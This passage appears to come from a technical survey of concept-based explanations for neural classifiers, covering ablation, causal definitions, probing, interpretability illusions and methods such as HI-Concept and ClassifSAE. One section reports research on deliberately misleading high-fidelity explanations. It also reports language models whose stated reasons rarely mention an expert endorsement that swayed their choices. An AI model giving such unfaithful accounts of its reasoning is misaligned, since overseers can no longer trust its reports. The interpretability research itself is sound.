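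Correlations between scores require less computation than group ablations, but they do not always reveal redundancy. In the four-class example, when the classes are equally common, no two of the three coordinates are correlated, yet any two determine the third.

Another approach is to remove the most important parts first and then test the others again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this with language-model circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task. Removing the main circuit reveals backups that seemed weak while it was intact. An experimenter could similarly remove concept i and then measure the effect of also removing concept j. If j matters only after i is removed, the surrogate can use j in place of i. Twenty concepts form only 190 pairs, so testing them all would be easy. Testing pairs would still miss cases like the first example in this section,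 where the decision changes only after all 20 concepts are removed.

### Overdetermined decisions

Philosophers have long studied this problem as overdetermination. Ablating a single concept is a but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose a committee of 11 passes a motion unanimously. The motion would still have passed without any one member's vote, so by the but-for test no member's vote caused it to pass.

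Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation that handles such cases. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, set out its modified version, which has three conditions. A set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if

- the events and the outcome both happened;
- changing the events would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had;
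- no smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

If six of the 11 members had voted against, the motion would have failed by six votes to five, but five changes would not have been enough. Any six votes together are therefore an actual cause of the motion passing, and each vote is part of such a cause. Halpern also calls each part of a cause a cause.

Concepts can work in the same way. Suppose 20 concepts each add 0.5 to the lead of the chosen class, but the constant in the sum favours the rival class by 7.2. The lead is then 2.8. Removing five concepts reduces it to 0.3, and removing a sixth flips the decision. Every group of six is therefore an actual cause of the decision, although removing any single concept does not change it.

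Holding other variables fixed makes it possible to identify a cause even when a backup would compensate for its removal. Suppose a researcher ablates attention layer 18 and holds layer 20 at the output it had in the intact model. If the model's preferred word changes, layer 18 was a cause of the original prediction, even though layer 20 would have made up for its absence. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the original layer or the compensating one is responsible for an output, and suggest that Halpern's framework may help answer this. Their definition of the direct effect also holds everything else fixed in this way.

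A concept can therefore help cause a decision even if removing that concept alone would not change the decision. This makes the but-for test a poor way to tell whether a concept played any part in a decision, though it is still the right test for predicting the effect of a particular edit.

### Searching for minimal sets

Some recent methods look for groups of concepts instead of testing them one by one. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of group. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the method erases all the others. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. Kelly and Chockler prove that contrastive explanations over input features are actual causes in Halpern and Pearl's sense.

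In the example with a lead of 2.8, any 15 of the 20 concepts form an abductive explanation and any six form a contrastive one, so a single decision has 15,504 abductive and 38,760 contrastive explanations. Any group of 15 must share at least one concept with any group of six. Abductive and contrastive explanations overlap in this way more generally, and one of Canizales and colleagues' search algorithms uses each kind to find the other.

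They applied their method to image classifiers, using vocabularies of 150 to 300 named concepts whose directions came from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. One contrastive explanation for pictures of ships consisted of the presence of "bay" and the absence of "countryside". Erasing both changed the prediction, but erasing either one alone did not, because the set is minimal. Ablating one concept at a time would therefore have missed both.

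Searches often found hundreds of explanations per image, and sometimes thousands, but many images shared the same ones. For most of the behaviours studied, such as correctly recognising ships, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image. Explanations with one or two concepts generally applied to more images than longer ones. The search may have favoured short explanations, since one of the three algorithms was limited to sets of at most two concepts.

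The groups can also reveal strange dependencies. When CLIP itself was the classifier, the concepts "fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely shared explanations for satellite images of annual crops. CLIP may rely on a spurious pattern, or the directions for these two concepts may not match their names.

To make the search feasible, Canizales and colleagues assume that the classifier is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. They report evidence for this in their models, but it isn't true of every classifier. In the coin example, erasing one head changes the answer and erasing a second changes it back. Kelly and Chockler show that image classifiers can also violate monotonicity. In one picture of a ladybug, a small group of pixels was enough to produce the label "ladybug", but adding a few more pixels from the same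 picture changed the label to a young newt.

Kelly and Chockler's own method doesn't assume monotonicity. It extends ReX, a tool that ranks pixels by their causal responsibility for the classification. In the basic form of that measure, responsibility is 1/(k + 1) for something that becomes decisive once k other things have changed. A vote in the unanimous committee has a responsibility of 1/6, because five other votes would have to change first. Each concept in the example with a lead of 2.8 also has a responsibility of 1/6, but its Shapley value would be 1/20 regardless of how many concepts could be removed without changing the decision.

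On average, about 4% of an image was sufficient to reproduce its label. A set that was both sufficient and necessary, and that also reproduced the classifier's original confidence, took about 53%. Part of the difference comes from requiring equal confidence, and part comes from redundancy, because hiding the sufficient 4% often leaves enough of the image for the classifier to assign the same label.

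Finding exact minimal sets is computationally hard in general, so Kelly and Chockler approximate them. The problem is much easier when the concepts feed directly into a linear output layer. For each rival class, one can sort the concepts by how much they contribute to the chosen class's lead over that rival, then remove them from largest to smallest until the rival scores higher. The shortest list of removed concepts across all rivals is a smallest set that changes the decision, so the decision withstands the removal of any smaller number of concepts.

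## Concepts that predict the output but are not used by the classifier

When concepts are redundant, removing one that the classifier uses may not change the output. Zhao and colleagues explain small effects differently, suggesting that the classifier may not use the concept at all.

A hidden state may contain features that drive the classifier's output alongside features that merely accompany them. Both kinds predict the classifier's decisions, so optimising an extractor only for reconstruction does not favour the features the classifier uses. Similarly, ice cream sales predict sunburn, but banning ice cream would not prevent it. The two are correlated because hot weather increases ice cream sales and comes with the strong ultraviolet light that causes sunburn.

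One of the concepts ConceptSHAP finds for BERT on AG News may predict BERT's output even though BERT doesn't use it. Its top words include "one", "two", "new", "gt" and "lt" (the last two are probably leftovers from web-page code), and Zhao and colleagues report an average impact of 0.000 for it. Such words could be more common in some news categories than in others without BERT relying on them. But a concept with no connection to the categories would also have an impact of zero, so the figure doesn't show that this concept predicts the output.

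HI-Concept is trained on the assumption that a concept merely correlated with the classifier's output has an impact close to zero. This assumption holds for some explanations and fails badly for others.

### Concepts that occur together

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, imagine a set of photographs in which cars and bicycles often appear together. A classifier could recognise bicycles without relying on cars, so that editing out the cars would leave its output unchanged. Many explanation methods would still give "car" as a reason for the label "bicycle". To avoid this, they define a concept's effect on a classifier f as

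CaCE = E[f(image) | do(concept present)] − E[f(image) | do(concept absent)]

The "do" means setting the concept while keeping the rest of the image fixed, rather than comparing images that happen to contain it with images that don't.

In one experiment, a network had to classify pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In the biased version of the data, 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green. Recolouring a bar still did not change the trained network's prediction, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an earlier explanation method, gave colour a score of 1.0.

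TCAV finds a direction in a classifier's activations that separates examples of a concept from other inputs, then counts how often a small step in that direction would raise a class's score. If a classifier labels bars by orientation and ignores colour, but most green bars are vertical, the direction that separates green from red probably also points slightly towards "vertical". That is enough to give green a TCAV score of 1.0 for the vertical class, because TCAV counts how often the class score rises, not by how much.

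High recovery accuracy gives some protection against correlates as loose as colour, which alone would reproduce only about 90% of the network's decisions. But if 20 signals each match the decision 75% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among them matches it about 99% of the time. Removing one signal would change the vote's result in only about 0.5% of cases. Twenty concepts that the classifier never uses could therefore produce both high recovery and tiny effects, although the effects would be tiny because the signals are redundant, not because the classifier ignores them.

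### The synthetic-shapes test

Zhao and colleagues tested their explanation on artificial images, adapting a design by Yeh and colleagues that scatters up to 15 shapes over a canvas. Only the first five shapes determine the labels. Zhao and colleagues paired each of the first five shapes with one of the next five, and each of the next five with one of the last five. At a setting of 0.75, a shape has a 75% chance of appearing if its partner is present and a 25% chance if its partner is absent. At 0.50, the shapes are independent.

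They trained a small image network at each setting and compared HI-Concept with ConceptSHAP. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Setting | Correlation between partners | ConceptSHAP recovery | ConceptSHAP accuracy change | HI-Concept recovery | HI-Concept accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 97.6% | 6.1 | 98.4% | 9.4 |
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 99.7% | 3.5 | 99.3% | 6.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 98.3% | 6.0 | 98.9% | 12.2 |

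Zhao and colleagues give HI-Concept's lead in accuracy change as 3.3, 3.4 and 6.2 points, and conclude that confounding widens the gap.

However, HI-Concept already leads by 3.3 points when the shapes are independent, so confounding can't be the whole cause. The lead barely changes between 0.50 and 0.65. If correlated shapes were displacing the relevant ones from ConceptSHAP's explanation, its effects should shrink as the correlation grows, but they are almost the same at 0.75 as at 0.50. The lead is wider at 0.75 because HI-Concept's effects increase.

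The experiment has only three settings, each with one random seed, and the three networks differ in accuracy (95.4%, 99.0% and 96.1%). The experimenters knew which five shapes mattered, so they could have run a more direct test by counting how many concepts from each method matched a relevant shape and how many matched an irrelevant partner. They show three of HI-Concept's concepts but don't report these counts. I think the experiment is weak evidence that confounding contributes to the gap.

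### A two-number example

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, a and b. The classifier outputs "positive" when a is above zero and "negative" otherwise, so it does not use b. In the data, half of the states are (1, 1) and half are (−1, −1), so b always equals a.

An extractor picks b as its only concept, and the decoder rebuilds the state as (b, b). This reproduces every hidden state exactly, so recovery accuracy is 100% and the squared error is zero. Ablating b in the surrogate turns every state into (0, 0), which gives "negative" for every input and flips half of the decisions. But setting b to zero in the real state gives (1, 0) or (−1, 0) and changes no decisions, because the classifier does not use b.

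Adding the reconstruction error back to the state does not help here because the error is zero. That edit subtracts everything the decoder contributed for the concept, including the copy in a's position.

The problem is that the extractor reads the score from one direction while the decoder writes it along another. If the upper part of the classifier is linear with weights w, and the decoder writes concept j's score zⱼ along the direction dⱼ, then ablating the concept changes the logit by

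change = −zⱼ (w · dⱼ)

In the example, w is (1, 0) and the decoder writes along d = (1, 1), so w · d is 1. The extractor reads b along (0, 1), whose dot product with w is 0. A correlate therefore has near-zero impact in the surrogate only when the decoder writes it into parts of the state that the classifier does not use.

Several explanations fit this data perfectly but give different results when someone removes a concept:

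| Explanation | Concept removed | Flip rate in the surrogate | Flip rate when the named coordinates are zeroed in the real state |
|---|---|---|---|
| b alone, rebuilt as (b, b) | b | 50% | 0% |
| a and b, rebuilt as (a, b) | b | 0% | 0% |
| a and b, rebuilt as (b, b) | b | 50% | 0% |
| a and b, rebuilt as (b, b) | a | 0% | 50% |
| PCA's single direction, (1, 1) | a and b together | 50% | 50% |

Zhao and colleagues' assumption holds for the explanation that copies each score back to its own place. When the decoder ignores a's score and uses b's twice, ablation wrongly indicates that the classifier uses b and not a. PCA produces one direction that mixes a and b. This direction has a real effect, but anyone who names it after b will wrongly conclude that the classifier uses b.

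Determining which of these explanations is right requires an input where a and b differ, however much data there is in which they are equal. For the state (1, −1), the classifier outputs "positive", while a decoder that writes (b, b) produces (−1, −1) and the surrogate outputs "negative".

The two text-classifier comparisons edited the reconstruction, so their high flip rates do not establish that the classifier uses those concepts. The same limitation applies to HI-Concept's training objective, which measures impact in the surrogate and so would not favor a over b.

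Unused correlates cannot fully explain low flip rates. If a set of concepts recovers the decisions, holding all their scores constant must change many of those decisions, because the surrogate then gives every input the same label. Unused correlates can lower the average effect when they are included alongside concepts the classifier uses, or when they are redundant with one another, but a complete set cannot consist entirely of concepts that have no effect even together.

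Reaching a method's maximum accuracy with a single concept is not a reliable sign of correlation, although Zhao and colleagues also treat it as a warning sign. In this example, a alone recovers every decision, and a is exactly what the classifier uses.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

Researchers who study language models found a similar problem with probes. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a hidden state. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

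Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed such properties from BERT's final hidden states and checked whether BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new probe did better than guessing the most common value. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. (The words were visible to it in this test.)

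| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing information about these boundaries slightly improved BERT's predictions. Grammatical role was the hardest property to probe, but removing it worsened BERT's predictions the most. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal (p = 0.871), though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

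Despite the result for phrase boundaries, BERT may still use them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have already processed them. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing information at random lowered it to 57.3%.

The large effects in the table are less secure. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's hidden state to erase grammatical role, so it must have removed much other information too. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with more precise methods. LEACE, a concept-erasure method, removed part of speech (12 types) with 12 directions instead of 240. Word accuracy fell only to 90.2%, so the apparent importance of this property shrank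 from 32 points to 4. When they repeated the original procedure for the two properties with the most categories, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones.

LEACE may remove too little, since it leaves non-linear traces that BERT could still use. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to repeat the phrase-boundary tests, but the method used in the original tests tends to remove too much, so it is unlikely to have missed a large effect.

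Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found the same separation in newer models. He gave them multiple-choice questions that included an expert's endorsement of a wrong answer, then asked them to explain their choice. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, the hidden state predicted the endorsed answer with an R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Erasing the direction that carried this information had no detectable effect on how the explanation began.

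In another model the corresponding direction did have an effect. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and fitted a direction in the same way, it reproduced 61–76% of that effect. A random direction with matching geometry had much less effect and would not have exposed the problem. Ablation studies of concepts could use the same control by comparing each concept with one that the same extractor fits to scrambled data. (He treats a failed control as leaving the question open, since the model could use the information through some other route.)

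### Edits that activate an unused direction

A probe can decode information that has no effect on the classifier's output. Interventions can also mislead, because they can change the output by altering a direction that the classifier does not use in normal operation.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The first coordinate varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero on real inputs but would change the output if it were changed. Only the third carries the input to the output.

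Consider a concept along (1, 1, 0), which leaves out the third coordinate. For x = 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and its component along this direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Subtracting that component leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), so the output is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0, the same as if the third coordinate had been deleted. The ablation makes the concept look decisive because the disconnected first coordinate gives it a score, and subtracting the component makes the dormant second coordinate nonzero.

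Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using swaps instead of ablations. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave something away, the model should name Mary as the recipient. They used gradient descent to find a direction in one feed-forward layer that would make the model act as if the two names had changed places. Swapping the component along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the whole layer's activity increased the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

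In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how the network represents information. They note that the direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of swaps, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting the preference by about half still matters, because several parts of the network contribute to the same decision.

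Wu and colleagues object mainly to the test that removes the unreadable part of a direction. They calculate that in the copying network, the genuine direction, (0, 0, 1), keeps only 20% of its effect under this test and would therefore fail it. That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues' definition of a swap requires rescaling it to unit length, and it then keeps its full effect. The misleading direction, (1, 1, 0), also keeps its full effect with rescaling, and without it keeps 40%, more than the genuine one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, although not quite for the reason they give.

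Another possible check is to compare a direction's effect with that of swapping the whole state, but this also has limits. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the misleading direction in the copying network has exactly the same effect as a whole-state swap. In GPT-2, a direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine has a larger effect than the whole-state swap (140.7% versus 123.6%).

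Part of this dispute is about the purpose of an explanation. An unusual direction may reveal something about what a network could do, as Wu and colleagues suggest, but it is poor evidence of what a classifier does with real inputs. The risk of relying on such a direction is probably greatest with methods that search for large effects. PCA is less likely to select a dormant direction because it finds directions along which real hidden states vary, and they hardly vary along a dormant one.

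### Accurate surrogates that leave out the real reasons

A whole surrogate can fail in the same way as concept b. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built accurate explanations that leave out the features a classifier relies on, and tested whether people would trust them.

The study used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. The classifier was a set of if-then rules that predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender, which the 47 law students in the study had named as the most important features to avoid. It ignored previous jail terms and failures to appear in court, the two features they most wanted it to use.

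Lakkaraju and Bastani then generated three explanations, also as if-then rules, and measured the fidelity of each, meaning the share of the classifier's predictions it reproduces. They showed 41 of the students either the classifier's actual rules or one of the explanations, and asked the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
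|---|---|---|
| The classifier's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations differ by less than two points in fidelity, but trust in them ranges from 10% to 88%. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the differences are very large. The researchers warned participants that the explanations were correlational, not causal, but the warning evidently did little to protect them.

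Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a misleading explanation can have perfect fidelity. They use essentially the two-number example, with a classifier that uses one feature and an explanation that uses an exact copy of it. They also prove a result for imperfect copies. Suppose the best unrestricted explanation and the best classifier that avoids the forbidden features each disagree with the classifier being explained on 1% of cases. If banning those features from the explanation does not reduce its accuracy further, a misleading explanation with at least 97% fidelity must exist. In general, the danger arises when someone can infer the forbidden features from other features, such as a postcode.

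The auditor of the recruitment classifier faces the same risk, since a concept list could reproduce 98% of decisions through correlates of gender alone.

Letting people question the explanation may help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other participants a tool that could show, for example, how the classifier treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier.

Their misleading explanations were deliberate, but explanations can also leave out an influence when nobody is trying to deceive. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the expert's endorsement made three models 64–68 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong answer it supported. When asked why, two of those models mentioned the endorsement in less than 2% of cases, and the third in 6.4%.

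## Training concepts to have large effects

A good reconstruction does not guarantee that removing a concept will change the output. HI-Concept, from Zhao and colleagues, addresses this by rewarding that change during training. ClassifSAE, from Le Bail and colleagues, gets larger effects without rewarding them, by concentrating information about the label in a few features. Other methods reward only reconstructions that preserve the classifier's output.

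### The four parts of HI-Concept's objective

HI-Concept builds on ConceptSHAP, which learns the concept directions together with a small neural network as decoder. Training minimizes the sum of four losses:

L = L_rec + L_reg + λₑ L_enc + λ_c L_cau

- The prediction loss, L_rec, is the cross-entropy between the classifier's class probabilities and the surrogate's. It is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical.
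- The regularizer, L_reg, pulls each concept towards its nearest hidden states in the training batch (32 out of 128) and pushes the concepts apart from one another.
- The auto-encoding loss, L_enc, is the mean squared error between the hidden state and its reconstruction.
- The causal loss, L_cau, is the change in output when concepts are removed, with a minus sign in front, so that minimizing the loss makes the change larger.

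ConceptSHAP has only the first two. With z for the concept scores, g for the decoder and ψ for the upper part of the classifier, the causal loss is

L_cau = −Σⱼ Σₓ |ψ(g(z)) − ψ(g(z with zⱼ = 0))|

The sum runs over the training inputs x and over a random selection of concepts j, in which each concept has a 20% chance of being included. (The main text describes removing the concept most similar to the input instead. The appendix recommends random selection, because always removing the top concept can spread the impact very unevenly.)

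This loss rewards changes in probability, whether or not the label flips. A fall from 0.99 to 0.60 counts almost four times as much as a fall from 0.55 to 0.45, although only the smaller fall changes a two-class decision. The loss also favours broad concepts, because it adds up changes over all inputs. A concept active on 5% of articles can reach at most a twentieth of the total possible for a concept active on every article. In Le Bail and colleagues' comparison, HI-Concept's concepts were active on more texts than ConceptSHAP's, though HI-Concept's lower activation threshold probably contributed.

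The auto-encoding loss is meant to make the removals meaningful. Zhao and colleagues argue that once the decoder can regenerate real hidden states from the concept scores, changing a score is a valid intervention on whatever generates those states. But the loss only measures reconstructions that use all the concepts. Nothing in the objective compares a state with one concept removed to any real hidden state, so the removals that the causal loss rewards could still produce unrealistic states.

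### Reconstruction first, effects later

Zhao and colleagues train for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and leave the causal loss off for the first 50. They say that accurate reconstruction and large effects are conflicting objectives, and report that learning both at once usually gives low accuracy. When they switch the causal loss on, they also freeze everything except the concept directions, so that the decoder does not lose its ability to reconstruct.

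Freezing the decoder limits how effects can grow. With a linear decoder and a linear upper part, removing concept j changes the logit by −zⱼ(w · dⱼ). The classifier's weights w and the decoder's direction dⱼ are now fixed, so only the score zⱼ can change. The concept directions and hidden states are scaled to a standard length before the score is computed, so lengthening a direction can't raise the score. The second half of training therefore has to rotate the concept directions, which changes how the scores are computed from the hidden state but not how the decoder uses them. HI-Concept's actual decoder is non-linear, so a concept's effect can also depend on the other concepts' scores, but the decoder's weights are also fixed.

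Zhao and colleagues exempt one concept, which they call the context concept, from the causal loss. It is meant to hold information that helps rebuild the hidden state but doesn't have to influence the output. They leave it out when they use the finished explanation.

### What each loss contributes

Zhao and colleagues retrained HI-Concept with one loss left out at a time to see what each loss does. The dataset is IMDB in their table's caption but AG News in the text. The text must be right, because the figures for the full method exactly match their main results for BERT on AG News and are far from those on IMDB. The last row below adds ConceptSHAP's result on the same classifier.

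| Training objective | Recovery accuracy | Average impact | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four losses | 99.90% | 0.058 | 10.54 |
| No causal loss | 99.92% | 0.029 | 2.95 |
| No auto-encoding loss | 93.46% | 0.028 | 6.11 |
| No regularizer | 95.76% | 0.041 | 6.23 |
| No prediction loss | 68.00% | 0.035 | 17.41 |
| ConceptSHAP (no causal or auto-encoding loss) | 93.46% | 0.025 | 4.44 |

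Adding the causal loss more than triples the accuracy change and doubles the average impact, while lowering recovery by only 0.02 points, or about two articles in 7,600. Staged training nearly eliminates any conflict between the objectives on this classifier.

Without the auto-encoding loss, the causal loss raises the accuracy change only 1.7 points above ConceptSHAP's, compared with 7.6 points when both losses are used. The auto-encoding loss also accounts for all of HI-Concept's advantage in recovery here. The comparison with ConceptSHAP isn't perfectly controlled, since its activation threshold was 0.3 instead of 0.1, and every row comes from a single random seed. Still, HI-Concept's large effects seem to need both losses.

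Leaving out the prediction loss gives the largest accuracy change in the table, but the surrogate then disagrees with BERT on nearly a third of articles. Zhao and colleagues rightly say that such an explanation can't be trusted. Compared with the full method, removing a concept from this surrogate changes its agreement with BERT more but its probabilities less, so its average impact is lower. This would be expected if many of its predictions were close to a tie.

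### How the effects get large

When recovery is almost perfect, removing a concept changes accuracy by almost its flip rate. Adding up the changes for all the concepts then gives the average number of concepts per article whose removal alone would change the label. Assuming the averages cover all ten concepts, the causal loss raises this number from about 0.3 to about 1.1 for BERT on AG News.

For T5 on the same dataset, the average change of 72.37 points gives a total of about seven. An experiment that adds T5's concepts back in order of importance fits this figure. The first five concepts together recover no decisions at all, the sixth brings recovery to 49.7%, and the seventh brings it to 99.5%. Zero recovery is worse than guessing among four classes, so the incomplete surrogate was probably producing something other than a class name. (T5 generates words, and Zhao and colleagues grouped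 everything except the class names into a category called "Other".)

T5's concepts are therefore rather like the coins in the earlier example, useful only as a complete set. This arrangement satisfies the causal loss just as well as one in which each concept influences the class separately.

The number of concepts matters too. Zhao and colleagues tried 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100 concepts for BERT on AG News. Five gave the largest effects, probably because five is close to the number of classes, but ten gave better recovery. The method failed to learn with 50 or 100.

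The only setting that Zhao and colleagues recommend tuning is λ_c, the weight on the causal loss. They note that raising it usually increases the effects and lowers recovery accuracy, but they publish no results for a range of weights. They used a weight of 1 everywhere except for BERT on IMDB, where they used 3. That is also the only case in their comparison where HI-Concept recovered fewer decisions than every other method. The higher weight may be the reason, but confirming that would require a run at a weight of 1.

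### ClassifSAE

ClassifSAE starts from a TopK sparse autoencoder, which scores every feature and keeps only the K highest, here 10. Le Bail and colleagues reserve a small group of features, 20 in their experiments, as the concepts. They add two terms to the usual reconstruction loss.

The first addition is a linear classifier that learns to predict the language model's label from the 20 concept scores alone. It is trained together with the autoencoder, so its errors also change the features, pushing label information into the reserved group. The remaining features can hold whatever else is needed to rebuild the hidden state.

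The other addition is a penalty on features that are active too often. The training batches contain 500 texts and the target rate is 10%, so each feature can be active on 50 texts without penalty. If a feature is active on more, the penalty adds its scores on all but the 50 texts where it scores highest to the loss. Le Bail and colleagues introduced this penalty because some features of the ordinary autoencoder were active on a very large share of the texts and strongly correlated with one another. The label classifier has a weight of 1 in the total loss, while reconstruction and the penalty each have a weight of 0.01.

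The penalty also favors dividing each class into narrower topics over using one concept per class. Each class makes up 25% of AG News, so covering it takes at least three concepts if each is active on no more than 10% of articles. On IMDB, which has two equal classes, it takes at least five. For GPT-J on AG News, Le Bail and colleagues show one concept for technology corporations and another for cybersecurity and spam.

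This objective does not measure the effect of removing a concept. Le Bail and colleagues suggest that effects increase because training reduces redundancy, since the label classifier has only a few active scores and does best when they do not duplicate one another.

Sparsity probably contributes more directly. Only about two of the 20 concepts are active on a typical text, so the decision depends only on those two and the decoder's fixed starting vector. If the ablation removes the only active concept, the reconstruction is just the starting vector, which produces the same label for every text, so the decision changes unless it was already that label. However, the larger effects occur only on texts where a concept is active. Multiplying each model's average flip rate by the share of texts on which concepts are active gives ClassifSAE a larger effect over all texts than the ordinary autoencoder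 on the four smallest models, but a smaller one on the three largest.

Le Bail and colleagues tested the two additions separately and together on Pythia-1B with AG News, using autoencoders with 512, 2,048 and 4,096 features. With neither addition, the concepts had the weakest effects and the lowest coherence at every size. The label classifier greatly increased the average change in probability on texts where a concept was active, especially in larger autoencoders. The penalty mainly improved coherence, and the concepts were most coherent when it was used alone. Using both gave the best balance between effect and coherence.

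### Training without the language model

ClassifSAE trains only on stored hidden states and the labels that the language model assigned, so it doesn't run the model during training. HI-Concept and ConceptSHAP must pass each reconstruction through the model's remaining layers, and HI-Concept does so again with concepts removed. The table gives Le Bail and colleagues' training times on AG News, measured on the same type of graphics processor and rounded to the nearest minute.

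| Method | BERT (110M) | Pythia-1B | GPT-J (6B) | Llama (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 9 min | 24 min | 33 min | 46 min |
| HI-Concept | 11 min | 31 min | 56 min | 84 min |
| ClassifSAE | 3 min | 5 min | 14 min | 14 min |

On Llama, ClassifSAE takes 83% less time than HI-Concept. The advantage should grow when the model is cut at an earlier layer, because more of the model is left to run. These times are all modest for a task done once per classifier, but PCA is much faster. In Zhao and colleagues' own timings for BERT on AG News, PCA took 2.5 seconds and HI-Concept took 37 minutes.

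During training, ClassifSAE's added linear classifier takes the 20 concept scores directly as input. Recovery accuracy instead depends on decoding those scores into a hidden state and passing it to the language model. ClassifSAE is not trained on this step, so a concept may carry information about the label that the decoder doesn't put where the language model uses it. This may be one reason why ClassifSAE's recovery accuracy averages about two points below HI-Concept's.

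It may also make ClassifSAE less suitable for early layers. Le Bail and colleagues found that its recovery accuracy generally declined as they moved the cut towards the input of Pythia-1B and GPT-J. They attribute this to hidden states that do not yet contain a complete, task-specific summary of the text. A linear classifier has trouble predicting the label from such states, even when the remaining layers would later compute it.

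### Sparse autoencoders trained on the output

Several methods train the reconstruction to preserve the network's output without rewarding the effect of any single concept. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out that an ordinary sparse autoencoder may use features to represent patterns in the data that hardly matter to the network. Their end-to-end version drops the reconstruction error on the hidden state and instead minimizes the KL divergence between the network's output distributions with and without the autoencoder, plus a penalty on the size of the feature scores. The network's weights stay fixed.

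They tested it on GPT-2 small, with autoencoders of up to 46,080 features in the middle of the network. Inserting an autoencoder always makes GPT-2 somewhat worse at predicting the next word. With the same number of active features, the end-to-end version increased prediction loss by less than 45% as much as an ordinary autoencoder did. The end-to-end version needed 28 active features per word to reach about the same loss as an ordinary autoencoder with 69.

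However, the reconstructed states led to activations in later layers that were much further from the original ones than those produced by an ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions, even though the final outputs were similar. Training with a different random seed also produced quite different features. This is an example of many different sets of directions being nearly equally complete, which makes it hard to accept any one set as the features that GPT-2 uses.

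Braun and colleagues largely fixed both problems by also penalizing the squared error of the hidden states in later layers. This version reached a slightly lower loss with 37 active features, and its features were similar from one seed to the next. When a language model wrote and tested descriptions of the features, they scored at least as interpretable as an ordinary autoencoder's. Both versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary autoencoder.

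The extra penalty would do little for the text classifiers discussed here, because a cut just before the output leaves few or no later hidden states to match. Braun and colleagues worked with text generation rather than classification, and they report no results for removing individual features. Their experiments show that fewer features can account for the output, but not whether each of those features has a larger effect.

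### Adding the output to matrix factorization

FACE, from Bhusal and colleagues, keeps the reconstruction error and adds the output to it. In the notation used earlier, where A holds the hidden states, U the scores and V the concept directions, it minimizes

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ KL(ψ(A) ‖ ψ(UVᵀ))

with no negative numbers allowed in U or V. The first term is ordinary non-negative matrix factorization, and the second compares the classifier's probabilities before and after reconstruction.

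Bhusal and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to show that a small divergence guarantees similar probabilities. In terms of total variation distance, the guarantee is

distance ≤ √(KL / 2)

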